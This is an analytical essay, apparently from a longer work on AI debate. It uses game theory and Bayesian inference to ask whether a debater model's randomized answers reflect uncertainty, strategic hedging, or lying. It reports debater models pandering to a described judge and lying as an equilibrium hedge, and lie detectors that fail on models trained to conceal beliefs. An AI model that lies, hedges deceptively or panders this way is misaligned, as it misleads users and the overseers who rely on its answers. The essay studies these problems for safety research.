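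To test whether a mixture expresses uncertainty, researchers could train a copy of the debater to output probabilities under the quadratic scoring rule, using questions whose answers they can verify. They could then compare these probabilities with how often the original gives each answer. If the copy gives the parser a probability of 0.98 but the original answers "parser" in a third of runs, uncertainty is a poor explanation of the mixture. It is a plausible explanation if both numbers are near 0.7. The comparison should cover many questions, because the judge's win rates could produce the same 70% by accident on a single question. The test assumes that the extra training hasn't changed the copy's knowledge.

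### Whose uncertainty a mixture can be

A mixture may describe someone else's uncertainty about the debater even when it doesn't express the debater's own uncertainty about the truth. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed how a player can look random without randomizing. Each player acts on a small reason to prefer one choice, and the opponent can't see that reason.

The kicker in the penalty example might feel slightly better about shooting left on some days than on others. Suppose each player's private leaning is worth up to five percentage points of scoring chance in either direction, with all values equally likely. In equilibrium, the kicker shoots left unless he leans right by more than about 1.2 points, so he shoots left 62% of the time. The keeper dives left 69% of the time. If the leanings are worth at most one point, the frequencies are 60.4% and 69.8%, close to the 60% and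 70% of the original game.

Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, as the players' private leanings shrink, the frequencies of their choices approach the mixed equilibrium, even though each player almost always strictly prefers the choice it makes. Game theorists call this purification.

In the parser example, a debater might find one argument slightly easier to make on a given run and choose the answer that goes with it. An observer would see frequencies close to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The debater's private leaning is about which answer to give, not where the bug is. As long as the leanings are small, their distribution hardly affects the frequencies, which still depend on the judge's win rates.

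Private evidence about the bug itself is more informative. Suppose the debater sees a crash log that the user can't. The log points to the parser in 60% of crashes and to the driver in 40%, and is right 90% of the time in both cases. If the judge finds the truth, the debater should always follow the log. Over many crashes, the user sees a 60/40 split and might take it for doubt, giving "driver" only a 40% chance of being true when the debater says it, but each answer has a 90% chance of being true.

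However, this explains variation between crashes, not between runs on the same crash. Given the same log, the debater would give the same answer every time. A debater that investigates before answering may vary even on the same crash, because it may read different files on different runs. Researchers can check for this by saving the evidence and reasoning from one run and resampling only the final answer many times. If the answer no longer varies, the debater was acting on what it found; otherwise, the randomness is in the choice of answer.

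Purification also requires the information to be private. Two copies of the same model that read the same log can use it to predict each other, so the log doesn't make either of them unpredictable. Acting on private information can be hard to distinguish from randomizing. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) shows that, under fairly weak conditions on the players' information, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one that gives everyone almost the same expected payoff, whatever the other players do. Win rates alone may therefore not reveal whether a debater randomizes.

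Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, work with the interpretation of a mixture as what the other player expects. For two players, they prove that these expectations form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other expects. ("Knows" here means "assigns probability 1 to".)

To prove this, suppose the opponent thinks the debater might say "parser". The opponent knows that the debater is rational and knows what the debater expects the opponent to say, so "parser" must be a best response to those expectations. The same is true of every answer that either debater thinks the other might give. Both mixtures therefore contain only best responses, so they form an equilibrium. A debate has only two players; with three or more, the result would need stronger assumptions.

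In the parser example, the 1/2 for the memory chip would then be the opponent's credence that the debater will blame the chip. Both debaters can still be certain that the chip is fine. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what the salesman expects because he knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. Self-play can create a similar situation, because each debater trains against a copy of itself with the same habits.

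Osborne and Rubinstein object that the belief interpretation predicts very little, only that each player makes some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In the parser example, all three answers are best responses, so a debater that always told the truth would be consistent with that prediction, as long as its opponent didn't realize it always did so. The belief interpretation therefore doesn't explain why a debater would give the answers in particular proportions over a hundred runs.

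Deliberate randomizing would explain the proportions, but that explanation is also open to doubt. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual interpretation of a "strategy" doesn't fit how game theorists use the concept, and that this often causes confusion. On mixing, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that people usually randomize to influence others. Tax authorities audit at random, but they want taxpayers to know the audit rate and aren't indifferent between rates. Children playing a guessing game try to outguess and mislead each other instead of choosing at random.

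Osborne and Rubinstein also criticize the appeal to private leanings. If a manager's decisions depend on breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could change how often the manager makes each choice, and so upset the equilibrium.

The doubts about deliberate randomizing seem weaker for language models than for people, because a model's network outputs probabilities and a program draws from them. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* also gives a reason for real randomizing when a player thinks its opponent might discover its mixture. In that case, a player randomizes whenever the equilibrium support contains a cycle of best replies, as it does in the parser example. The breakfast objection is harder to dismiss. In Foster's tests, one model always picked the option that came first in the prompt, and a debater with that habit would change how often it gave each answer whenever users changed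 the order.

### Can a designer make the mixture match?

A designer might try to choose payoffs that make the equilibrium mixture match the debater's credences. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a closely related goal is impossible. It studies the same chatbot game as Liu and colleagues, where the models always give a response that 51% of raters prefer to its only alternative. A designer who wants to represent the minority may prefer a model that gives that response only 51% of the time.

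Let π be the target distribution, with a positive probability for each of n responses. The payoffs must satisfy two conditions:

- If both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant C that doesn't depend on π or n.
- If they give different responses i and j, the payoff is f(πᵢ/πⱼ), where f is a smooth function that is the same for every pair, every target and every n.

Shi and colleagues prove that no payoffs of this kind make π the unique equilibrium strategy for every possible target.

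The second condition uses ratios because comparisons between responses can reveal them. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard model of preferences in chatbot training, raters prefer response i to response j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), which depends only on the ratio πᵢ/πⱼ. Comparing two responses doesn't reveal πᵢ itself or the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model.

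To be the only solution, π must have the same expected payoff against every response the opponent could give. Shi and colleagues take at least five responses and move a little of the target probability from one to another. The payoffs stay equal only if f has the form f(x) = a/x + b. Substituting this back gives b = C + (n − 1)a, so f depends on n, which violates the second condition. f can avoid this dependence only if a = 0, but then all payoffs are the same and every strategy is an equilibrium.

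The result carries over fairly directly to credences. If either answer i or answer j is true, the probability that it is i is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). So if debaters have the same calibrated credences on each of many questions, and we count only the debates in which one of the two answers is true, a judge who finds the truth would produce exactly the win rates of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, with credences in place of the target. Therefore, no smooth payoff based on these win rates can make debaters sample in proportion to their credences for all credences and all lists of answers.

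Under most natural payoffs, a debater's mixture doesn't express its uncertainty. Shi and colleagues show that players always give an unbeaten response if the payoff for any win rate above one half is at least as high as for a tie, and the payoff for any win rate below one half is lower. However generously a designer rewards clear wins within these limits, an unsure debater would still always give its best guess.

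Payoffs that depend on the number of answers, n, can work, since n is known when the list of answers is short. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the first debater earns n − 1 if both debaters give the same answer. If the first gives i and the second gives a different answer j, the first loses πⱼ/πᵢ. If the target credences are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first debater gives the three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. But the second gives them about 9%, 30% and 61% of the time, so it gives the least likely answer most often. The designer also needs to know the ratios between the credences to set these payoffs, and a designer who knows them doesn't need to look at the mixture.

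Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could work, and what happens when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Their theorem rules out only an exact match, so a payoff might still bring the mixture close to the target. The theorem doesn't apply to proper scoring rules, which score a stated distribution once the truth is known, rather than comparing one answer with another.

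## Telling a hedge from a lie

Uncertainty about the truth alone gives a debater no reason to vary its answer, but a debater whose answer is predictable may lose to an opponent that exploits this. In the image experiment by Irving and colleagues, for example, the judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8. This was probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one couldn't show a dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke. An opponent that can count on hearing "5" therefore has a good reason to say "8".

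A blind spot like this makes a debater hedge only if another answer can beat the one that the judge overrates. If nothing beats "8", both debaters say "8" every time, and the result is a constant lie. In the parser example, the judge overrates the memory chip, which beats the parser but loses to the driver. The debater then wins more often by varying its answer, because its opponent could otherwise predict it.

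### Defensive mixing

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, call this behavior defensive mixing. They study teams of language models that work on a task together, and argue that debate can leave a team stuck in a poor way of working. In their example, one model proposes a solution and another criticizes it. If the proposer always makes the same proposal, the critic can prepare a counter-argument, so the proposer varies its proposals and the critic varies its style of criticism. The models guard against each other instead of settling on the best solution.

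Their lemma gives a lower bound on how much a debater loses by randomizing. Suppose a debater gives every possible answer with probability at least p, and in at least a share q of debates, its best and worst answers to what the opponent did differ in value by at least Δ. Then the debater falls short of the best answer by at least p × Δ × q on average, because in those debates it gives the worst answer with probability at least p and loses at least Δ when it does.

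The lemma assumes a minimum probability p, so it doesn't explain why a debater would randomize. Xie and colleagues say this minimum could come from forced exploration or a training bonus for randomness, neither of which is a defense against anyone.

The shortfall also isn't an avoidable mistake, because it compares the debater's answer with the best reply to an answer the debater couldn't see. In the parser example, p is 1/6, Δ is 0.6 in win margin and q is 1, so the bound is 0.1. The actual shortfall is 0.37. A debater that saw the opponent's answer first would win 68% of its debates instead of 50%, but one that has to choose without seeing it can't win more than 50% against the equilibrium mixture.

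Xie and colleagues also derive that debate loses at least a fixed amount of total reward in every round of learning. This result needs more assumptions, and the parser example violates two of them. The first is that a gain for one player raises the total reward of all players, which is impossible when one debater's win is the other's loss. The second is that a single policy is the best reply to everything the opponent does. A debater with such a policy would have no reason to hedge, but in the parser example the best reply is different for each of the three answers.

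Their measurements come from a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a shared score. Two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, stayed frozen while a small added network learned to choose their moves. When the models exchanged three rounds of debate-style messages before each move, the normalized entropy of their choices stayed above 0.6 throughout training. This measure is usually scaled so that 0 is a pure strategy and 1 means all options are equally likely. With two options, an 85/15 split has a normalized entropy of about 0.6, and the parser mixture has one of 0.92. The team's total reward settled about 0.14 below that of the reference strategy.

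These results show that models can keep randomizing after debate-style exchanges, but they are weak evidence that the randomizing is defensive. Hanabi players want the same outcome, so neither gains by predicting and countering the other's move. The game also has no judge to persuade and no question with a true answer.

### Changing the judge, then the evidence

Unlike a credence, which depends on the evidence, a hedge depends on the judge and the opponent. Researchers can test which one a debater's mix of answers reflects by changing the judge while keeping the evidence fixed, and then doing the reverse.

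Suppose a new judge is better at spotting the flaw in the case for the driver, so the parser, which is the true answer, beats the driver in 90% of debates instead of 80%. The debater has learned nothing new about the bug, so a mixture that expresses its credences should stay the same. An equilibrium hedge changes, because the share of each answer depends on the win margin between the other two. The debater now says "parser" in 29% of runs instead of 33%, even though the parser beats the driver more often. An opponent that says "parser" now gains more whenever the debater says "driver", so the debater has to blame the driver less often and the chip more often, and some of the extra probability for the chip comes from the parser.

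Raising each margin by 0.2 in turn has these effects:

| Margin raised | T (parser) | L1 (driver) | L2 (chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| T over L1, from 0.6 to 0.8 | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| L1 over L2, from 0.4 to 0.6 | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| L2 over T, from 0.2 to 0.4 | 29% | 29% | 43% |

In every case, the only answer the debater gives more often is the one whose own margins haven't changed. This pattern would be hard to explain by the debater's credences. The third row also shows that the debater can tell the truth more often when the judge is more easily fooled about the two false answers.

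A frozen debater won't adapt to a new judge on its own, so researchers have to retrain it with that judge or describe the judge in its instructions. Detecting the fall from 33% to 29% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,500 answers before the change and 1,500 after. Detecting the rise to 43% takes only about 400 of each. Collecting this many answers is practical because the debaters only have to answer, not argue.

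Retraining may also stop before the debater reaches equilibrium. The language models in Foster's experiment took an option more often when its prize went up, although in equilibrium the frequency would have stayed the same. A debater that did likewise would say "parser" more often when the case for the parser got stronger. That would still show that it was following the judge, but its mixture wouldn't be an equilibrium hedge.

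Researchers can also change the opponent. If the opponent always says "parser", a debater that retrains against it has nothing to hide and should blame the chip every time, which wins 60% of debates. A milder change is to vary how much the opponent can learn about the debater. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* models players who differ in how likely they think the opponent is to find out their mixture. A debater certain that it won't be found out has no need to conceal anything.

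For the reverse test, researchers give the debater new evidence about the bug and keep the judge and opponent the same. A debater that samples in proportion to its credences might go from saying "parser" in 70% of runs to 95%, while a pure hedge would stay at 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. But if the debater can quote the new evidence to the judge, such as a crash report, the win rates change and so does the hedge. The debater should therefore see the evidence without being able to use it in the debate. Otherwise, researchers need to measure the win rates again and recalculate the hedge.

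Some debaters may respond to both kinds of change, which suggests they are partly hedging and partly expressing uncertainty. A debater that responds to neither may have a habit, such as picking whichever option comes first in the prompt.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran an experiment much like the judge test. They asked four language models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating each question five times and also rewording it, and kept the 145 on which every model took a consistent position. Before a debate, they asked a model which side it wanted to defend, and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's position. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice.

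All four models often switched to the side that the judge would favor, but they did so much less often when they were told nothing about the judge. Since the question was the same in both cases, the description of the judge caused the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they had a judge to convince but no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

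This is evidence of pandering, which isn't the same as hedging. A debater that panders picks the side this judge likes and could do so on every run, whereas a hedging debater must be unpredictable. Switching sides didn't help the models, because the real judge had instructions to be objective, and all four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and no one had trained them to win debates. Training with a real judge should teach a debater which switches help it win.

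### What counts as a lie

If a debater's mixture of answers follows the judge, we know why it varies its answers, but not whether it believes them. Carro and colleagues point out that many debate experiments treat defending the wrong answer as lying, although a debater that believes that answer isn't lying.

The traditional definition of lying, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions. A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. The listener doesn't have to be fooled either. A child who knows she has homework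 but says she has none has lied even if no one believes her.

Philosophers disagree about whether a lie requires an intention to deceive. According to the essay *Lying and Deception*, several have recently argued that it doesn't, and that saying something you believe to be false can be enough.

The disagreement matters for debaters because it is hard to say what a trained network intends. The traditional definition also fits AI systems badly because it requires the speaker to believe the listener is a person. The encyclopedia lists robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among the things that no one can lie to. Taken literally, this means a debater could lie to a human judge but not to a language model that gives the same verdicts.

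*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) offers definitions that avoid these problems. In Sobel's model, a sender knows the state of the world and sends a message to a receiver who doesn't. Some messages have an accepted meaning, such as "the bug is in the parser or the driver". A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the true state. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or on how the receiver reacts.

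Deception, in contrast, depends on what the receiver comes to believe. A message m is deceptive if the sender had another message n available such that

belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth),

where p is less than 1 and the belief after n gives the truth some probability. In other words, m leaves the receiver further from the truth than n would have.

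A message can therefore be a lie without being deceptive. If everyone knows that letters of recommendation exaggerate and discounts them correctly, the letters contain lies but deceive no one. A sender can also deceive without lying, by leaving out part of the truth when a full account was possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before.

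By these definitions, a hedge can also be a lie. In the parser example, the debater lies in two thirds of runs because it is hedging. The judge test can identify the hedge, but researchers need to know the debater's credences to find the lie. They could get these from a copy of the debater trained with a proper scoring rule, for instance.

What counts as a lie is less clear when the debater is unsure. Suppose its credences are 0.40 for the parser, 0.35 for the driver and 0.25 for the chip. If "believes false" means having a credence below one half, every answer is a lie, including the debater's best guess, the parser.

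Sobel would want to call it a lie if a weather forecaster with expert information that the chance of rain is 95% reported a chance of 5%. But he isn't sure how to classify probabilistic statements in general, partly because an observer may be unable to tell what the forecaster knew. He also notes that when the language allows only unqualified statements, the sender and the receiver can both benefit if a sender who is nearly certain of something states it as fact.

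In a debate, it seems more useful to compare the possible answers with each other. An answer is insincere if the debater thinks another is more likely to be true. By this standard, the best guess is always sincere, though it may sound more confident than it should. A debater with credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in three answers, which gives each answer with matching frequency, is then insincere in 30% of runs, even though the mixture expresses real uncertainty.

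### Bluffing with three cards

A poker player can deceive without speaking. Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn analyzed in 1950, is a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a King, a Queen and a Jack. The first player either bets another chip or checks, which means betting nothing. After a bet, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. After a check, the second player may bet.

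In one equilibrium, the first player always bets with the King, never bets with the Queen, and bets with the Jack a third of the time. The Jack can't win if the second player calls, so a bet with the Jack is a bluff.

Suppose the second player holds the Queen and sees a bet. Before the bet, the first player was equally likely to have the King or the Jack. Because the first player bets three times as often with the King, the probability of the Jack is now 1/4. Calling costs one chip and may win the three in the pot, so on average it gains

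1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0.

The second player would always call with the Queen if the first player bluffed more often, and always fold it if the first player bluffed less often. The second player calls with the Queen a third of the time, which makes bluffing and checking equally good for a first player with the Jack.

The second player may know this strategy exactly and still end up with a less accurate belief. When the first player has the Jack and bets, the second player's probability for the Jack falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A check would have raised it to 1, since in this equilibrium the first player never checks with the King. So the bet is deceptive by Sobel's definition, but it isn't a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning as a statement about the cards.

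Sobel defines a bluff as a deceptive act that the player wouldn't have chosen if the other player had known the truth. He finds that when a player with private information randomizes in an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, that player is almost always bluffing.

A hedging debater misleads someone other than its opponent. In poker, the opponent who mustn't see through the bluff is also the person it misleads. In the parser example, the opponent knows where the bug is, so the hedge only hides which answer the debater will give. The judge or the user, neither of whom is a player in the game, may form a wrong belief about the bug. Unlike a bet, a debater's answer has an accepted meaning, so it can be a lie as well as a deception.

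The first player in Kuhn poker can give up bluffing without losing more on average. Every rate of bluffing with the Jack from zero to one third is part of some equilibrium, as long as the player bets three times as often with the King. In all of these equilibria, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The parser example, however, has only one equilibrium, so a debater that stops giving false answers can expect to win less often once the opponent adapts.

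### Is a randomized false answer a lie?

The simplest reason to call this lying is that the user hears one answer, not a mixture. "The bug is in the memory chip" has a plain meaning, and the debater believes it is false. Choosing it at random doesn't change that. A witness who rolls a die to decide whether to tell the truth still lies if the roll comes out that way. If lying also requires an intention to deceive, the debater shows that intention by arguing for the chip, because it wins only if the judge accepts that answer over the opponent's.

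One objection is that a debater can't deceive a judge who knows its strategy. A judge who knows that the debater blames the chip half the time can take this into account, as an employer does with glowing letters of recommendation. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whose work Sobel discusses, use "deception" in a way that supports this objection. They call a belief false only if it doesn't fit the prior information and the equilibrium strategies. By that definition, no one who understands the equilibrium can be deceived in it.

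This objection is about deception, not lying, since a statement can be a lie even if no one believes it. Even for deception, the objection only partly succeeds. If a debater gives its answers in the same proportions wherever the bug is, an informed user learns nothing from them and can't be deceived. But if the proportions depend on where the bug is, the answers carry information, and sometimes the debater's answer will leave the user further from the truth than another answer would have. The second player in Kuhn poker is in this position. Sobel gives a similar example in which a sender sometimes reports that things are good when they are bad, and the receiver can pay to check. The receiver knows exactly how often the sender lies, but still makes a worse decision whenever a false report goes unchecked.

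The two views differ mainly in whether they consider the average over many runs or each run separately. An informed user's beliefs are correct on average but may be badly wrong on a particular run, and a programmer who replaces a working memory chip has acted on a single run. Even so, an informed user may be better off with a debater that sometimes lies than with one that reveals nothing. Sobel makes the same point about a class of communication games, where receivers prefer informative equilibria with some harmful messages to equilibria in which messages mean nothing.

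The objection also assumes a very well-informed user. To discount an answer correctly, the user has to know how often the debater would give each answer, depending on which one is true. Those frequencies follow from the judge's win rates for every pair of answers. A user who knew all that would know exactly where the judge goes wrong, and could probably improve the judge instead.

Another objection is that arguing for an assigned side isn't asserting anything. When a defense lawyer argues for acquittal or a student argues for the motion in a debate contest, the audience knows they are playing a role. The traditional definition of lying allows for such roles. An actor who speaks false lines doesn't lie, because he doesn't intend the audience to believe them. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" may just be using a polite code they both understand.

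This is a good defense for debaters in many experiments. In Irving and colleagues' digit game, for example, the debater that defends a false digit is following the experimenters' instructions, and the experimenters know which side is false.

In the actual proposal, under the heading "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues write that debaters choose what to argue for, unlike lawyers and debate contestants. They add that no debater is rewarded for fooling the human, so the method doesn't explicitly train for deception. Their sample instruction tells the judge to pick the debater that said "the most useful true thing", so a debater that gives an answer presents it as true.

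Pressure to give false answers isn't the same as a role that everyone understands, though a defender of the debater could argue that the reward leaves it little choice. In the parser example, training pushes the debater toward false answers, but nobody assigns them. A salesman on commission who misdescribes a car is lying, even if honest salesmen earn less. The pressure does show a limit of the 2018 argument, because a judge whose preferences form a cycle can reward lying even when the rules don't force anyone to lie.

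The argument that a debater isn't lying because it is playing an assigned role is weakest after training, when a user asks a question and gets an answer without a debate. No opponent challenges the answer, and the user has no reason to think the model is playing a part. The network still produces the probabilities it learned in training, even though it no longer needs to hedge against an opponent.

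## What one sampled answer tells the judge

A programmer who asks the finished system where the bug is may get one answer and no debate, though Irving and colleagues suggest that the debater could simulate debates first to strengthen its answer. If the answer is "in the memory chip", how far the programmer should believe it depends on how often the debater would say the same thing if the bug were somewhere else.

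### Bayes' rule for one answer

Let P(w) be the user's probability, before hearing anything, that the world is w (for example, that the bug is in the parser). Let m(a | w) be the chance that the debater gives answer a in that world. After hearing a, the user's probability for w should be

P(w | a) = P(w) × m(a | w) / Σᵥ P(v) × m(a | v).

The sum runs over all possible worlds v and only makes the probabilities add up to one. So each world's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance of hearing a in that world.

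Suppose the question is whether the bug is in the parser, and the user starts with a probability of 0.6 for "yes". The debater knows the truth and lies 20% of the time. It says "yes" with probability 0.8 if that is true and 0.2 if it isn't, so after hearing "yes" the user should believe it with probability

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.86.

Other rates of lying give these results:

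| Debater lies in | Probability of "yes" after hearing "yes" | After hearing "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of runs | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.86 |

At 50%, both answers are equally likely in both worlds, and the user learns nothing. A debater that lies 80% of the time is as informative as one that lies 20% of the time, because a user who knows the rate can reverse its answers. (On a yes/no question, such rates would have to come from a tie, a habit or unfinished training.)

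Users rarely know how often the debater gives the wrong answer. If 20% and 50% seem equally plausible, the user should apply the average, 35%. A "yes" then raises the probability that the true answer is yes only from 0.60 to 0.74.

A debater's accuracy is a poor guide to how informative its answer is. If the correct answer is "yes" for 60% of questions, a debater that always says "yes" is right 60% of the time, but its answer shouldn't change anyone's mind.

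### One draw fits several readings

Suppose the user thinks a crash is equally likely to come from the parser, the driver or the memory chip. An unsure debater has read a crash log that the user can't see. Its credences are calibrated. On every crash they are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each ordering of the three locations is equally common. The debater draws its answer in proportion to these credences, so it is right 54% of the time.

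An informed debater knows where the bug is. It names the correct location 54% of the time and otherwise names one of the two wrong locations at random.

If either debater says "the parser", the user should assign a probability of 0.54 to the parser and 0.23 to each of the other locations. The user couldn't tell the two debaters apart from one answer on each of a thousand crashes, even after learning where every bug was, because both would be right about 540 times and spread their errors in the same way. But the unsure debater is reporting its doubt, if clumsily, while the informed one is lying in 46% of runs. The answers also wouldn't show whether the informed debater lies as a hedge, since that depends on what an opponent would do if the debater stopped lying.

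Asking about the same crash many times does separate these two debaters. The unsure one splits its answers 70/20/10, and its most frequent answer is right on 70% of crashes. The informed one splits them 54/23/23, and its most frequent answer is always right. If the bug's location is known for 20 crashes, the chance that the unsure debater's most frequent answer is right on all 20 is below 0.1%.

Counting answers can never prove that a debater is unsure, however often anyone asks. An informed debater could use a 70/20/10 split on every crash, giving the true answer the 70% share on 70% of crashes, the 20% share on 20% and the 10% share on 10%. Its answers would then match the unsure debater's, though training a debater to win gives it no particular reason to do this.

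### An answer from the three-way cycle

In the parser example, the debaters gave the true answer in 1/3 of runs, the lie L1 in 1/6 and the lie L2 in 1/2. A user who doesn't know where the bug is can't tell which answer has which role, so let the roles rotate with the truth. Call the parser A, the driver B and the chip C. If the bug is in A, then B is L1 and C is L2, as before. If it is in B, then C is L1 and A is L2. If it is in C, then A is L1 and B is L2. The debater's answers then have these chances:

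| Bug is in | Debater says A | Debater says B | Debater says C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

With equal priors, the column for A gives the user's probabilities after hearing A: 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. The probability of A hasn't changed. B is now the best guess even though the debater named A, because when the bug is in B, the debaters' most common lie is A.

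A user who guesses B is right half the time, while one who takes the answer at face value is right a third of the time, no better than a blind guess. One answer removes only 0.13 of the user's initial 1.58 bits of uncertainty. To gain even that much, the user has to know the equilibrium, which requires knowing the judge's win rates in each world. A training penalty for moving away from the reference policy would also change the chances in the table.

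### What more evidence would add

Repeated draws help if the user knows what to expect from them. In this example, a user who knows the table and hears 20 independent answers will typically reach odds of about 100 to 1 in favor of the true location. A user who goes by the most frequent answer will usually pick L2, which is false.

Researchers who study lying in language models use repeated draws to establish what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, defines a model's default belief as the position it takes consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To test for this, the researchers sample five responses to each question at temperature 1 (where the model draws from its unaltered probabilities). They discard questions the assistant gets wrong and count later contradictions of the default belief as lies. The equilibrium mixture in the parser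 example would give five identical answers only 3.5% of the time. But a debater that gives the same answer in 87% of runs would give five identical answers about half the time, so five draws can miss a moderate amount of mixing.

The opponent's answer is a second draw, and two draws can help the judge distinguish debaters that look identical after one. Suppose the opponent is a copy with the same information, and both say A. For the informed debater that tells the truth 54% of the time, agreement raises the probability of A from 0.54 to 0.73. For the unsure debater, it rises only to 0.65, because the copies share a misleading log. In the three-way cycle, agreement on A lowers the probability of A from 0.33 to 0.29 and raises the probability of B to 0.64. Agreement between two debaters is therefore good evidence for their answer only if the game doesn't favor a particular lie.

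Questions with known answers help distinguish ignorance from lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) treats hallucination and lying as separate behaviors with separate probabilities. Among questions a model can answer, its rate of lying is the share it answers falsely when given a reason to lie. Researchers could compare a debater's answers on solved bugs with those of the same model before debate training, instead of training a copy with a scoring rule. If the original model found far more of the bugs, ignorance is unlikely to explain the debater's false answers, unless training damaged what the model knew.

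Training can also change what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might be producing the words by reflex. They tested four lie detectors on such a subject model's answers: one was a language model that read the subject's written reasoning, one used the probabilities of the subject's yes/no replies to follow-up questions, and two used the subject's internal activations.

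The three detectors that didn't read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 81% to 85% (50% is chance) on models that had only been prompted to lie. On 13 models that the researchers had trained to conceal something, the median was 50% to 65%. The detector that read the reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs in that same reasoning. If a detector with 65% accuracy errs equally often in both directions, its alarm raises the probability of a lie from 50% to only 65%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

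A user with access to the model's output probabilities can sometimes read the whole mixture from a single run. If the debater answers in one word without reasoning first, the user can see the probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 before the model samples an answer. The user then doesn't need to sample hundreds of answers, but still can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the mixture is a credence, a hedge or a habit. If the debater reasons before answering, the final probabilities reflect only that line of reasoning, so the user has to sample many lines of reasoning to estimate the mixture.

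### A judge who acts on the inference

A judge could make the same calculation as the user, but acting on it would change the game. The equilibrium was derived from fixed win rates, and those rates change if the judge starts discounting answers.

Suppose one debater says A and the other says B. The chance of this pair is 1/18 if the bug is in A, 1/6 if it is in B and 1/12 if it is in C, so the probabilities that the bug is in A, B and C are 0.18, 0.55 and 0.27. A judge who relies on these probabilities and ignores the arguments picks B. By the same reasoning, C beats B and A beats C. Each answer always beats one of the others and always loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the new equilibrium, the debaters give each answer a third of the time, wherever the bug is, so the judge learns nothing from their answers.

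Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. The speakers' messages carry no information, so the listener may as well ignore them, and the speakers then have no reason to make them informative. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) derives a similar result for competitive debate in general. If both debaters have unlimited ability to present evidence for their own side, a rational judge makes as many errors with the transcript as without it.

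That assumption is strong. Irving and colleagues make the related point that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never revealed. Real debaters can often point to something the judge can check, such as a line of code or a quotation, but a debater defending a false answer may have nothing comparable.

A judge who knows even a little about the answer can do much better. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge who has to pick the expert from two speakers. The expert knows the true state, a number between −1 and 1, and the other speaker, the quack, knows nothing about it. Both want the judge to pick them. The judge sees a noisy signal of the state and can rule out any claim too far from that signal.

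In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack draws claims at random with the same frequencies as the expert's, so the judge can't tell them apart by counting how often each makes each claim. But only the expert's claims are correlated with the truth, and the judge can detect this by comparing the claims with a signal of the truth. If the signal can be off by up to 0.3, the quack's claim is consistent with it about 27% of the time. The judge identifies the expert with certainty in the other 73% of cases and is right about 86% of the time overall.

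The judge also has to favor the more extreme claim when both claims are possible, even though they are then equally likely to be the expert's. Moderate claims are more often consistent with the signal, so if the judge tossed a coin instead, the quack would have a reason to stay near the middle. Honesty in this equilibrium therefore depends on how the judge decides even when the judge can't tell who is right.

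The model differs from debate in an important way, because one speaker is ignorant, while in the parser example both debaters know the truth and either may lie. But Hörner and Onuchic show that a judge who thinks strategically needn't end up with babbling speakers, as long as the judge has some independent evidence.

### The winner follows the same mixture

It might seem safer to run the debate at deployment and use only the winning answer. In equilibrium this doesn't help at all.

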